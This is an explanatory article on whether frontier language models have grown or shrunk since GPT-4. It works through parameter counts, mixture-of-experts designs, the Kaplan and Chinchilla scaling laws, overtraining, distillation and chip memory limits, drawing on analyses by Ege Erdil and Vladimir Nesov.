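# The size of frontier AI models since 2023 and whether they have shrunk

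## What model size means and how it grew up to GPT-4

The size of a language model is its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that the model then uses to predict what comes next in a text. For several years, parameter count was the most visible measure of progress in the field. Frontier models, those among the most capable at the time of their release, grew more than ten-thousandfold between 2018 and 2023, if the unofficial figure for the last of them is right. By then most leading developers had stopped publishing sizes, so outsiders have had to estimate whether frontier models have since kept growing, levelled off or shrunk.

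### Parameters, tokens and experts

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and multiplies that list by large tables of other numbers, called parameters. In the transformer, the design behind the GPT models and their rivals, these tables sit in a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which carries information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately.

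*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a model's parameter count as roughly 12 times the number of layers times the square of the width, where the width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. OpenAI's GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, so the formula gives 174 billion, within one percent of the published 175 billion. The formula leaves out the embeddings, a table with one row for every token in the vocabulary, but they hardly affect the total for models of GPT-3's size. Kaplan and colleagues excluded embeddings from their counts, while DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022 included them. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) examines this mismatch.

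GPT-3 is a dense model, meaning it uses all its parameters for every token. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, a layer has several parallel feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. An MoE model's size can be given as its total parameters or as its active parameters, which are the ones it uses for a given token.

Mixtral 8x7B, from the French company Mistral AI, is small enough to work through by hand. It is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download the parameters and check the count. Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, describe 32 layers with 8 experts each, of which the router picks 2 per token. One expert has about 176 million parameters. Eight of them in each of 32 layers make 45.1 billion, and two in each layer make 11.3 billion. The attention blocks and embeddings, which all tokens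 share, add about 1.6 billion to both figures. That gives 46.7 billion total and 12.9 billion active, which the paper rounds to 47 and 13. (The name suggests 8 times 7, or 56 billion, but only the feed-forward blocks come in eight copies.)

### What each kind of size governs

Total parameters set the memory a model needs, because the whole model has to stay in memory even when only some experts are in use. The router chooses experts separately for every token at every layer, so an operator can't load just a few of them for a biology question. Jiang and colleagues also found no obvious sorting by subject, with biology abstracts and philosophy papers going to much the same experts.

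The number of bytes also depends on how precisely the operator stores each parameter. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b has 116.8 billion total and 5.1 billion active parameters, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). At 16 bits each, a common format, the parameters would fill about 234 gigabytes. OpenAI stored the expert parameters at 4.25 bits each, which reduced the file to about 65 gigabytes without changing the parameter count. This let the model run on a single 80-gigabyte chip.

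A model's total parameter count also limits how many facts it can store. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on invented biographies to control exactly how much information the training text contained. The models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. An MoE model with 32 experts had only 1.3 times less capacity than dense models, although it used just 8.8 percent of its parameters for each token.

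Synthetic biographies are a clean but narrow test, and real models show a similar pattern. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested open-weight models of known size on obscure factual questions. Among the MoE models, total parameters predicted scores better than active parameters did, accounting for 67 percent of the variation compared with 41 percent.

Active parameters set the computation per token. In generating a token, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N active parameters needs about 2N operations. Training costs more, because the procedure must also work out how to adjust every parameter, and that backward step takes about twice the work of the forward one. The sum is 6N operations per training token, and for D tokens of training text the training compute C is

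C ≈ 6ND.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) estimates GPT-3's training compute at 3.14 × 10²³ operations by multiplying 6 by 174.6 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Mixtral, an MoE model, needs about 26 billion operations to generate a token, while a dense model with the same total number of parameters would need 94 billion. This saving is the reason to build MoE models, but they are harder to serve than dense ones because of irregular memory access and uneven loads across experts, according to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026).

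Both rules ignore the part of attention that needs more compute as the text gets longer. Brown and colleagues wrote that attention as a whole typically used under 10 percent of the compute for the models they analysed, which processed at most a few thousand tokens at a time. But by the fuller formula in Kaplan and colleagues' paper, a model as wide as GPT-3 would use as much compute on the ignored part as on everything else once the text reached about 147,000 tokens.

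The training formula also shows why compute is a poor stand-in for size. The research group Epoch AI, in *Trends in AI* (2026), finds that the training compute of frontier language models has been growing about fivefold a year. A developer can use the extra compute to increase N, D or both, so compute can rise fivefold without the model getting any larger.

### From GPT-1 to GPT-4

OpenAI released its first GPT model in 2018. The model specifications in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues) list 12 layers, a width of 768 and a vocabulary of about 40,000 tokens, but no parameter count. By the formula above, the layers have 85 million parameters, and the embeddings add another 31 million, about a quarter of the total. The usual figure of 117 million comes from the GPT-2 paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*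 (Radford, Wu and colleagues), which describes a 117-million-parameter model as equivalent to the original GPT.

That successor, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion parameters when OpenAI announced it in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). Other groups then reached 8, 11 and 17 billion in quick succession. GPT-3 followed in May 2020 with 175 billion, ten times as many as any earlier dense language model and about 1,500 times as many as GPT-1 two years before. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) found in *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* that language models grew by seven orders of magnitude (factors of ten) from 1950 to 2018, then by another five in four years. They also found that few models after 2020 had between 20 and 70 billion parameters, and suggested that researchers who wanted to beat GPT-3 mostly built larger models.

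OpenAI published the size of GPT-3 but not of GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cites competition and safety as reasons to withhold details of the architecture, "including model size", along with the hardware, training compute and data. The commonly used figure of 1.8 trillion parameters comes from leaks. If it is right, GPT-4 was about ten times the size of GPT-3 and 15,000 times the size of GPT-1. But the same leaks describe an MoE model, so 1.8 trillion is the total parameter count, and the number of active parameters grew less than tenfold from GPT-3, which was dense.

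Charts of model size rarely show this change in the quality of the data. Epoch AI grades the certainty of the entries in its database, and the notes to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explain the grades. "Confident" entries, which rest on primary or otherwise reliable sources with technical details, have a 90 percent interval of a factor of 3 either way. The factor is 10 for "likely" entries, such as those based on a detailed leak, and 31 for "speculative" ones. Each grade reflects the least certain of a model's compute, parameters and data, so the parameter count may be better known than the grade implies. Even so, on a curve from GPT-1 to GPT-4, the last point is less certain than the first three.

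In December 2024, Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, argued in *Frontier language models have become much smaller* that frontier models had stopped growing and begun to shrink in 2023. Erdil estimated that the frontier models at the time, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were probably about a tenth the size of GPT-4.

### What "shrunk" can mean

Erdil compared the total parameter counts of the best models then commercially available with GPT-4's. The measure, the models and the baseline were all reasonable choices, but each could have been different. As a hypothetical example, Alder and Birch are MoE models from 2023 and 2026, each the most capable of its year.

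| | Alder (2023) | Birch (2026) | Birch relative to Alder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1 trillion | 3 trillion | 3 times |
| Memory at 8 bits per parameter | 1 terabyte | 3 terabytes | 3 times |
| Active parameters | 250 billion | 50 billion | one fifth |
| Operations per generated token | 500 billion | 100 billion | one fifth |

Whether frontier models grew or shrank from Alder to Birch depends on the measure. Birch has three times as many total parameters, which determine how many chips are needed to hold it, but it does 80 percent less arithmetic for each answer. If models before Alder had been growing tenfold every three years, that trend would have put Birch at 10 trillion parameters, and it has less than a third of that. Training compute doesn't settle the question either. If Birch learned from ten times as many tokens as Alder, its training took twice the compute, even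 though it has a fifth of the active parameters.

The choice of model matters as much as the choice of count. Developers sell efficient models that are cheaper and faster than their flagships. Suppose Birch's developer also offers a version with 300 billion total parameters, and it handles nine in ten requests. The developer's most used model is then smaller than Alder, but its most capable one is larger. A company may also have trained a still larger model that it doesn't sell. That model might be too expensive to sell, or be used only to produce training material for smaller models, so it wouldn't appear in price lists or speed tests. Claims about "frontier models" based on products for sale can't rule out such a model.

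Erdil used two baselines, GPT-4 itself and the growth trend from earlier models. Reported size grew tenfold in the 33 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4. At that rate, it would have grown by a further factor of 4.4 in the 21 months between GPT-4 and Erdil's article, to nearly 8 trillion parameters, which Erdil put at "close to 10 trillion". The gap between these baselines widens with time. By December 2026 the trend reaches more than 40 trillion, so a model released now with 5 trillion parameters would be almost three times the size of GPT-4 but less than an eighth of the size projected by the trend.

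A different starting year can remove the reversal. Electronic Specifier's *Frontier AI model growth slows as "small" models scale up* summarises a spring 2026 analysis by the consultancy Omdia, which put the growth of frontier models at around 5 percent a year since 2021, after a more than hundredfold rise between 2019 and 2021. Five percent a year adds up to less than 30 percent over five years, so by this measure sizes levelled off two years before GPT-4 came out. This is probably because research groups had already built MoE models with more than a trillion parameters in 2021. Those models were the largest of their day but not the most capable. A series that starts with them shows little later growth, while one that starts with GPT-3 includes the tenfold increase to GPT-4.

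Erdil gave about an 80 percent chance that most next-generation models, probably due in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4. Erdil also gave about a 60 percent chance that frontier models would grow less than tenfold in the three years after that release, which would be slower growth than from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If both forecasts held, frontier models would soon be larger than GPT-4 again but would fall further behind the earlier trend.

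## Theory: why developers had reason to train smaller models after 2023

Erdil attributed the reversal to a revised scaling law, a surge in demand for AI products, distillation from larger models, longer reasoning before each answer, and synthetic training data. Scaling laws are formulas, based on many training runs, that predict a model's quality from its size and the amount of its training data.

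### Kaplan and Chinchilla

Scaling laws measure a model's quality by its loss, which is how badly it predicts text. Researchers calculate the loss by taking the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging over a large sample. Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, because nobody can always know how a sentence will continue.

Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls smoothly with more parameters, data and compute. Doubling the parameters cut it by about 5 percent. They also found that the best model size grows as the 0.73 power of compute, and the best amount of data only as the 0.27 power. So with ten times the compute, a developer should train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as many tokens. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. The large models that followed fit this advice. DeepMind's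 Gopher had 280 billion parameters and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, three times as many as GPT-3, but all three models were trained on 270 to 300 billion tokens.

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) reached a different answer in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best split of compute between parameters and training tokens in three ways. First, they trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and picked the best one at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets, tried many sizes within each, and looked for the size with the lowest loss. Third, they fitted a single formula for loss to all the runs. The three methods gave exponents for model size of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, so parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate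 as compute increases. With ten times the compute, a developer should use roughly 3.2 times as many of each.

Hoffmann and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how much training adjusts the model at each step. Developers usually lower it during a run, and results are best when the decrease ends at about the same time as the training data. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model and treated the loss partway through a long run as the result of a shorter one. The learning rate was still too high at that point, so short runs looked worse than they would have with a schedule matched to their length, which distorted the estimate of how the best model size grows with compute. Many of Kaplan's models were also very small, with under 100 million parameters.

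To test their law, Hoffmann and colleagues used as much compute as Gopher's training had taken to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0 percent, and did better in 51 of the subjects. It also needed only about a quarter of the compute to run. The paper acknowledges that this compares only one pair of large models, but the gap is too large to dismiss easily.

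### The rule of 20 at GPT-4's scale

Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, gave the field its rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. The formula for training compute is C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. If D = 20N, this becomes C = 120N². A common outside estimate of GPT-4's training compute is 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. Under the rule, a dense model trained with that much compute would have about 418 billion parameters and 8.4 trillion training tokens.

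Kaplan's law gives about 11 trillion parameters for the same compute, 26 times as many as the new law. But this figure extrapolates far beyond the law's data. Kaplan and colleagues expected their formulas to break down at or before roughly 9 × 10²³ operations, give or take a factor of ten, and GPT-4's estimated compute is 24 times that. A model with 11 trillion parameters was never a realistic plan, but the gap shows that the new law favored smaller models.

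The figure of 418 billion is less certain than the rule of 20 tokens per parameter suggests. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to replicate Hoffmann's third method by recovering data from 240 training runs from the colours of the dots in a published chart. The original fit was wrong because the fitting software had stopped too early. Hoffmann's error margins were also so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. The original coefficients put the best size for 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations at about 210 billion parameters, with 80 tokens per parameter. The refitted coefficients give about 460 billion, with 17 tokens per parameter, close to the rule of 20 and to Hoffmann's other two methods.

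Meta fitted its own scaling law for Llama 3, its 2024 family of open-weight models. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the best way to use 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations was to train a model with 402 billion parameters on 16.55 trillion tokens, or 41 tokens per parameter. At GPT-4's estimated compute, which is lower, the law gives around 300 billion parameters. Besiroglu and colleagues cite Bi and colleagues (2024), who found that higher-quality text favors fewer tokens per parameter, and so a larger model for the same compute. The theory therefore gives a range of about 200 to 460 billion dense parameters, without counting the compute needed to serve users.

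### Adding the cost of serving

The rule of 20 minimises loss for a fixed training budget, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that it is optimal only in that sense. A developer also pays for every token that the model reads or writes for users. At about 2N operations per token, the lifetime compute of a dense model is

6ND + 2N × (tokens served).

A smaller model uses less compute per token in both training and inference, but it needs more training tokens to reach the same quality. Overtraining means training a model on more tokens than the number that minimises the training compute needed to reach a given quality.

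Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, held the loss fixed and searched for the model size and amount of training data that minimised lifetime compute, meaning training plus inference. They found that a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much data could match a 30-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and, if each served 10 trillion tokens, use 28 percent less lifetime compute. When a model serves few tokens, the saving disappears and the rule of 20 training tokens per parameter is about right.

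The same trade can be worked for the 418-billion-parameter model. The refitted formula of Besiroglu and colleagues is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658.

The first term is the loss that no model can avoid. The second is a penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is a penalty for training on too little text. For a model with 418 billion parameters trained on 8.4 trillion tokens, the penalties are 0.0438 and 0.0391. Halving the number of parameters raises the size penalty to 0.0557. Keeping the same loss then requires lowering the data penalty to 0.0272, which takes 2.7 times as many tokens.

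| | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (operations) | Served tokens needed to repay the extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of 20 | 418 billion | 8.4 trillion | 20 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | none |
| Half the size | 209 billion | 23 trillion | 108 | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 18 trillion |
| A quarter of the size | 105 billion | 212 trillion | 2,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 179 trillion |

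The halved model takes 35 percent more compute to train but saves 418 billion operations on each token served, so it uses less compute overall after about 18 trillion tokens. Halving it again raises training compute to 6.3 times the original, and this second halving reduces overall compute only after 500 trillion served tokens. Below about 67 billion parameters, the size penalty alone exceeds the original model's total penalty, and no amount of training text would make up for it.

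Whether the extra training is worthwhile depends on demand. Sardana and colleagues cite sources from 2021 and 2022 that put demand for popular models at billions of tokens a day. At 4 billion a day, the savings from running the halved model would take 12 years to offset its extra training, and the model would be obsolete long before that. At 100 billion a day, they would take six months. Erdil's core argument is that developers had chosen model sizes mainly to economise on training, but demand after ChatGPT and GPT-4 probably far exceeded their expectations, which reduced the sensible size for the next model.

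By the same formula, though, the cheapest model shrinks slowly as demand grows. It has about 280 billion parameters for 18 trillion served tokens and about 190 billion for 100 trillion, a cut of about a third for more than five times the demand.

These results depend heavily on the coefficients. With Hoffmann's original ones, halving the model takes only 1.7 times the tokens and uses 14 percent less training compute, because 418 billion parameters is already far too many under that fit. The results could also underestimate how many tokens smaller models need. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 small models on between 10 and 10,000 tokens per parameter, and loss kept falling, but more slowly than scaling laws fitted to ordinary runs predict. Hoffmann's runs mostly stopped at around 100 tokens per parameter, so the halved model is at the edge of that range and the quartered one is far outside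 it. Halving looks worthwhile when demand is high, but quartering already looks bad on figures that are probably too optimistic.

### From Llama 2 to Llama 3

Meta's published figures illustrate overtraining. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens, or about 29 per parameter. In April 2024, Meta released Llama 3 70B, which has the same number of parameters but was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, or about 214 per parameter (Meta, 2024). Training it took about 7.5 times as much compute as training the Llama 2 model.

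The newer model was much better. A July 2024 version scored 83.6 percent on MMLU, compared with 68.9 percent for Llama 2 70B and the 85.1 percent that Meta measured for GPT-4. Extra tokens were only part of the reason. Meta had also improved its data, and the July 2024 version had further training to follow instructions, while the Llama 2 score is for the raw model.

Meta wrote that larger models could match its Llama 3 models with less training compute, but that smaller ones are "much more efficient during inference", meaning when the model is run. Under the refitted formula, a model of GPT-3's size trained on 3.5 trillion tokens should reach the same loss as Llama 3 70B with about 40 percent less training compute. Llama 3 70B would make up the difference after serving about 12 trillion tokens. Since the parameters are free to download, much of the saving from running a smaller model goes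 to other companies, but a model that is cheap to run also attracts more users.

Erdil cited this pair as a case of compute growing without size. But the comparison overstates the case, because Llama 2 70B was the largest model in its family and Llama 3 70B was not. Meta was still training a 405-billion-parameter model, which it released three months later. That model used about 45 times the compute of Llama 2 70B and was nearly six times as large, roughly the increase expected if parameters and data scale equally. Meta chose a size close to optimal for training the 405-billion-parameter model, and overtrained the smaller ones. So at the one large American developer that published its reasoning, overtraining held down the size of the smaller models while the largest model grew.

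### Distillation and the case of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Distillation is another way to get a good small model. A larger model, the teacher, supplies its probabilities for every possible next token, and the smaller one, the student, learns to match them. In ordinary training, a model learns only which token came next. One explanation for why distillation helps is that the probabilities of the wrong tokens also carry information. A simpler version trains the student on text the teacher wrote.

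In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) compared distillation with ordinary training. They trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. Distillation did better only if the student's compute stayed below a threshold, which rises with the student's size, and if the teacher already existed or had other uses. A developer that wants one small model and has no teacher would do better to train the small model directly. With enough data, ordinary training matches distillation even when a teacher is available.

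Past some point, improving the teacher also made the student worse, apparently because the student could no longer imitate it well. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that scoring text with a large teacher uses compute that could have trained the student for longer. These drawbacks matter least to a company that already has a finished flagship model and plans to make several efficient models from it.

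Erdil thought that OpenAI and Anthropic had probably distilled GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from larger models. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* describes speculation that Anthropic had trained Sonnet on synthetic data from an unreleased model, Claude 3.5 Opus. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that Sonnet was not trained "in any way that involved a larger or more expensive ...". He called Sonnet a "mid-sized model" that cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

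Amodei had some stake in the answer, since the essay argued that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had less of a cost advantage over American companies than people believed. Still, the denial is categorical and covers any kind of involvement, and Amodei was in a position to know, while Erdil was guessing. Unless new evidence turns up, it is better to assume that Anthropic did not distil Claude 3.5 Sonnet from a larger model. The denial does not cover GPT-4o or later Claude models, and "mid-sized" does not give a parameter count.

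If distillation didn't make a mid-sized model better than GPT-4, steady improvements in training methods may have, by letting developers reach the same quality with less compute. This cause appears in Amodei's essay but not in Erdil's list. Amodei guessed that better methods reduced the compute needed by about a factor of four a year. Under the rule of 20, a fourfold saving in compute halves the size needed for a given quality. But Amodei also wrote that companies use such savings to train more capable models, not cheaper ones. Better methods therefore explain why a model as good as GPT-4 could be smaller by 2024, but not why the best model of 2024 would be smaller.

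Distillation can also run in the opposite direction. In *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. These models then taught other models by grading the text that the students wrote. In every pair where the teacher was the weaker model, the student's best score exceeded the teacher's. A developer could therefore do the compute-intensive reinforcement learning with a small model and pass the skill on to a much larger one, so a report that a developer used distillation doesn't prove that the resulting model is small.

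### Long reasoning and synthetic data

OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Erdil used the example of ten reasoning tokens for each visible one. At that rate, a model generates 11 tokens for every token the user sees, and the halved model from the table makes up for its extra training after 1.6 trillion visible tokens instead of 18 trillion. Speed also matters more, because a model that writes at reading pace is fast enough for a chat but too slow if the user has to wait for thousands of hidden tokens first.

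Erdil also gives an argument for larger models. A smaller model can generate more reasoning tokens on the same compute budget, but it may become less coherent over a long text or miss patterns that a larger one would detect. As chips improve and budgets grow, the larger model should gain more from the extra tokens. Long reasoning therefore favours small models less as inference compute becomes more plentiful.

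Synthetic data is a weaker reason to train smaller models than it looks, because its effect on size depends on which model writes the data. Erdil reasoned that a developer can put more compute into each training token by having a model write it, perhaps discarding many drafts, and so raise training compute without adding parameters.

Suppose the model writes its own training data and keeps one draft in ten. Ten drafts cost 20N operations and training on the one it keeps costs 6N, so each useful token costs 26N instead of 6N. The budget then buys less than a quarter as much training, and by the refitted formula the best size falls by about half. Erdil's conclusion holds in this case. But suppose a separate model writes the data, at a fixed price per token. Training tokens are now scarce and expensive, and it pays to learn as much as possible from each one, which larger models do better. If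 the writing costs as much per token as the training, the best size for a fixed budget nearly doubles. (Both calculations assume that a synthetic token is worth as much as an ordinary one.)

Reinforcement learning resembles the first case, because the model generates its own attempts and a larger model needs more compute for each one. Developers who plan a lot of reinforcement learning therefore have some reason to choose a smaller model. In January 2025, however, Amodei wrote that every company was still spending little on this stage, so it can hardly have determined the sizes of the models Erdil was writing about. Spending was about to rise quickly, to hundreds of millions of dollars and more. The effect of this increase on the best model size is harder to calculate, because the Kaplan and Chinchilla laws predict loss on ordinary text, not success at tasks.

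### One-time shifts and lasting pressures

Developers could switch from Kaplan's law to Chinchilla's only once. They may have switched too early for this to explain much of the reversal, because Hoffmann and colleagues published Chinchilla's law a year before OpenAI released GPT-4.

The jump in demand was also mostly a one-time shift. Erdil expected spending on serving to grow more slowly afterwards than it had just after GPT-4. Growth in demand alone doesn't keep pushing model sizes down, because the best degree of overtraining depends on the ratio of served tokens to training tokens. If both grow at the same pace, the best degree of overtraining stays the same.

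Long reasoning and synthetic data were still spreading in December 2024. Erdil thought both had further to go, but that very small models would reach a limit. Distillation can continue as long as someone trains the teacher models. Better training methods reduce the size needed for a given quality every year.

Growth in training compute, however, favors larger models. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models grows about fivefold a year. If developers divide this growth equally between parameters and tokens, following Chinchilla's law, the best model size grows about 2.2 times a year, enough to undo a halving in ten months and a tenfold reduction in just under three years. At these rates, the changes of 2023 and 2024 could interrupt the growth of frontier models but not end it, as Erdil also predicted.

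### What the laws leave open

A scaling law estimates how much compute a model of a given size would need, but developers also weigh other factors. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists customer adoption, ease of deployment and chip memory among them. Compute budgets are also flexible, since a company can extend a training run. The paper's example is Llama 3 8B, which Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens. Under Chinchilla's scaling law, the best use of about the same compute would have been a model with about 70 billion parameters.

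Meta found that the curve of loss against model size flattens around its lowest point as compute increases, so a large model can miss the best size by a modest amount with little increase in loss. This makes it hard to infer an undisclosed size from a known compute budget. The formula itself is also still in dispute. Busbridge and colleagues got a better fit by adding an exponent to the sum of the two penalties. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a law that combines features of Kaplan's and Chinchilla's. On one set of runs, this law had less than half the error of the Chinchilla form when predicting the results of training on more data than the fit had covered. Overtraining calculations rely on this kind of prediction.

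For closed models, outsiders also don't know most of the inputs: the training compute, the number of training tokens, the expected demand and the share of the budget that went to reinforcement learning. Under the theory, a dense model of 200 to 400 billion parameters is a reasonable choice at GPT-4's level of compute, and Erdil estimated the same range for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on other grounds. But this agreement shows only that such sizes would have made sense. The calculations also assume a dense model. In an MoE model they limit only the active parameters, so a developer can follow them and still increase the total.

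## Theory: why larger total sizes became practical again

Adding experts to an MoE model mainly increases the memory it needs and hardly changes the arithmetic per token. Experiments with small models suggest that it helps to store many more parameters than the model uses for each token. Until about 2025, though, most companies' chips probably had too little memory to run a frontier model built this way without making it slow and expensive.

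### What extra experts add

For *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) trained MoE models at several fixed compute budgets and varied their sparsity, the share of experts that a token doesn't use. At every budget, the best sparse models had more total parameters, fewer active parameters and lower loss than the best dense ones. With fewer active parameters, each training token takes less compute, so a model can train on more tokens within the same budget.

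*Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, measures the saving. In small experiments, its developers kept 8 active experts and varied the total. To reach a given loss, a model with 64 experts needed 1.69 times as much compute as one with 384, while 128 experts needed 1.39 times as much and 256 needed 1.15 times. Each doubling between 64 and 256 experts therefore saved 17 or 18 percent of the compute but nearly doubled the memory. Moonshot settled on 384 because more experts would have complicated the infrastructure.

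The advice changes if memory is limited. Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, calculated the best number of experts for a given training budget and memory. With 10²³ training operations, it was 8 for a single 80-gigabyte chip and at least 32 for a server with eight such chips. With 10²⁴ operations, the best model for the single chip was dense, and the best for the server had 16 experts. A larger training budget favours more active parameters, which leave less room for idle ones in the same memory. (These are extrapolations, since the largest model in the study had 5 billion total parameters.)

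Lower loss also doesn't make a model better at everything. *Mixture of Parrots* (2024) found that adding experts improves memorization more than reasoning. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained models with 8 to 256 experts per layer on the same 125 billion tokens. Answers to trivia questions kept improving as the total parameter count grew, but results on school maths problems got worse past a certain size, even though training loss was still falling. Neither reinforcement learning nor longer reasoning removed this decline, though more active parameters did help. Reasoning was best at around 20 training tokens per total parameter. If that ratio holds for large models, which nobody has shown, a model with 2 trillion total parameters would need about 40 trillion training tokens, and one with 10 trillion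 would need 200 trillion.

Spreading experts over many chips also takes time. In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) fitted a scaling law to about 150 training runs at Amazon. When they counted only arithmetic, the sparsest model in their range was always the best. They then added the time a real cluster spends moving tokens between chips, waiting and doing many small multiplications. On 512 chips, the sparsest model took 1.7 times as long per useful operation as the densest. When they included this time, the best models had 12 to 27 times as many total parameters as active ones.

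The exact range depends on Amazon's hardware and software, and Sarkar and colleagues trust the ranking of designs more than any single optimum. But other work also describes a limit. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) lists routing, reading the experts from memory and traffic between chips as overheads that grow with the number of experts, and *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) cites large deployments in which communication limited how sparse the models could be. Moonshot's next model, described in *Kimi K3* (2026), has 2.8 trillion total and 104 billion active parameters, a ratio of 27.

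### The memory limit

To run a model quickly, an operator keeps its parameters in the fast memory attached to the chips. The same memory holds the stored context of every request in progress. This stored context consists of intermediate results for each earlier token, which the model reuses to generate each new one.

Stored context can take up a lot of memory. The standard attention design stores 2 × layers × width numbers per token, according to the formula Ludziejewski and colleagues use. For GPT-3, that is 2.4 million numbers, or 4.7 megabytes at 16 bits each. A conversation of 100,000 tokens, far longer than GPT-3 could handle, would take up 472 gigabytes. Newer designs store much less per token, but conversations have become longer and a server handles many at once.

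Reading only the experts in use saves little memory traffic when an operator serves many requests together, because different requests need different experts. If a router picked 8 of 384 experts at random for each token, a batch of 200 tokens would leave fewer than 2 percent of the experts idle. Batching is still worthwhile, because one read of the parameters serves the whole batch.

The chips also need fast links to each other. In an MoE model spread over several chips, each token's data has to travel to its experts and back at every MoE layer. The eight chips in an NVIDIA H100 server exchange data over fast links, but a slower network connects the servers. Sarkar and colleagues found that spreading experts over more chips helped in training as long as the chips were all in one server, but hurt when it took more than one. NVIDIA's GB200 rack extends the fast links to 72 chips, and NVIDIA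 says each chip can exchange 1.8 terabytes a second with the others.

The memory sizes in the table come from *Model size scaling in 2023–2031* (2026) by Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong. A model with 1.8 trillion parameters, the leaked figure for GPT-4, takes 1.8 terabytes at 8 bits per parameter. The last column assumes that the parameters fill half the memory and stored context fills the rest.

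| System | Fast memory | Share taken by a 1.8-trillion-parameter model | Largest model that fits in half the memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server, 8 chips | 0.64 terabytes | 281% | 320 billion |
| H200 server, 8 chips | 1.1 terabytes | 164% | 550 billion |
| GB200 rack, 72 chips | 14 terabytes | 13% | 7 trillion |

Three H100 servers could hold the model, but with only 6 percent of their memory left for context. Keeping half the memory free would take six H100 servers or four H200 servers. One GB200 rack holds the model with about 12 terabytes to spare. (The 30 terabytes NVIDIA advertises for the rack includes slower memory attached to its CPUs.) At 4 bits per parameter, every share in the table halves, so the model fits in one H200 server, though with little room for context.

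### Nesov's account

Nesov argues that these limits held model sizes down, especially in 2024. All the chips in a system read their own memory at the same time, so a GB200 rack reads its 14 terabytes in about 24 milliseconds, not much longer than the 20 milliseconds an H100 server takes to read 0.64 terabytes. But when a model spans several systems, with the first layers on one and later layers on the next, each token has to pass through them in turn.

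Nesov assumes that a user should get up to 80 tokens a second and that the model produces three tokens per pass, by guessing a few ahead and checking them together. Each pass can then take 37.5 milliseconds. If parameters fill half of each system's memory, a pass through N systems takes (N + 1)/2 times as long as reading one system's memory in full. Reading the parameters accounts for N/2 of this, and reading stored context accounts for the remaining 1/2, because each system reads only a fraction of its context at a time. At 4 bits per parameter, the largest models that fit within the time limit have 1.3 trillion parameters on two H100 servers, 1.1 trillion on one H200 server and 27 trillion on two GB200 racks.

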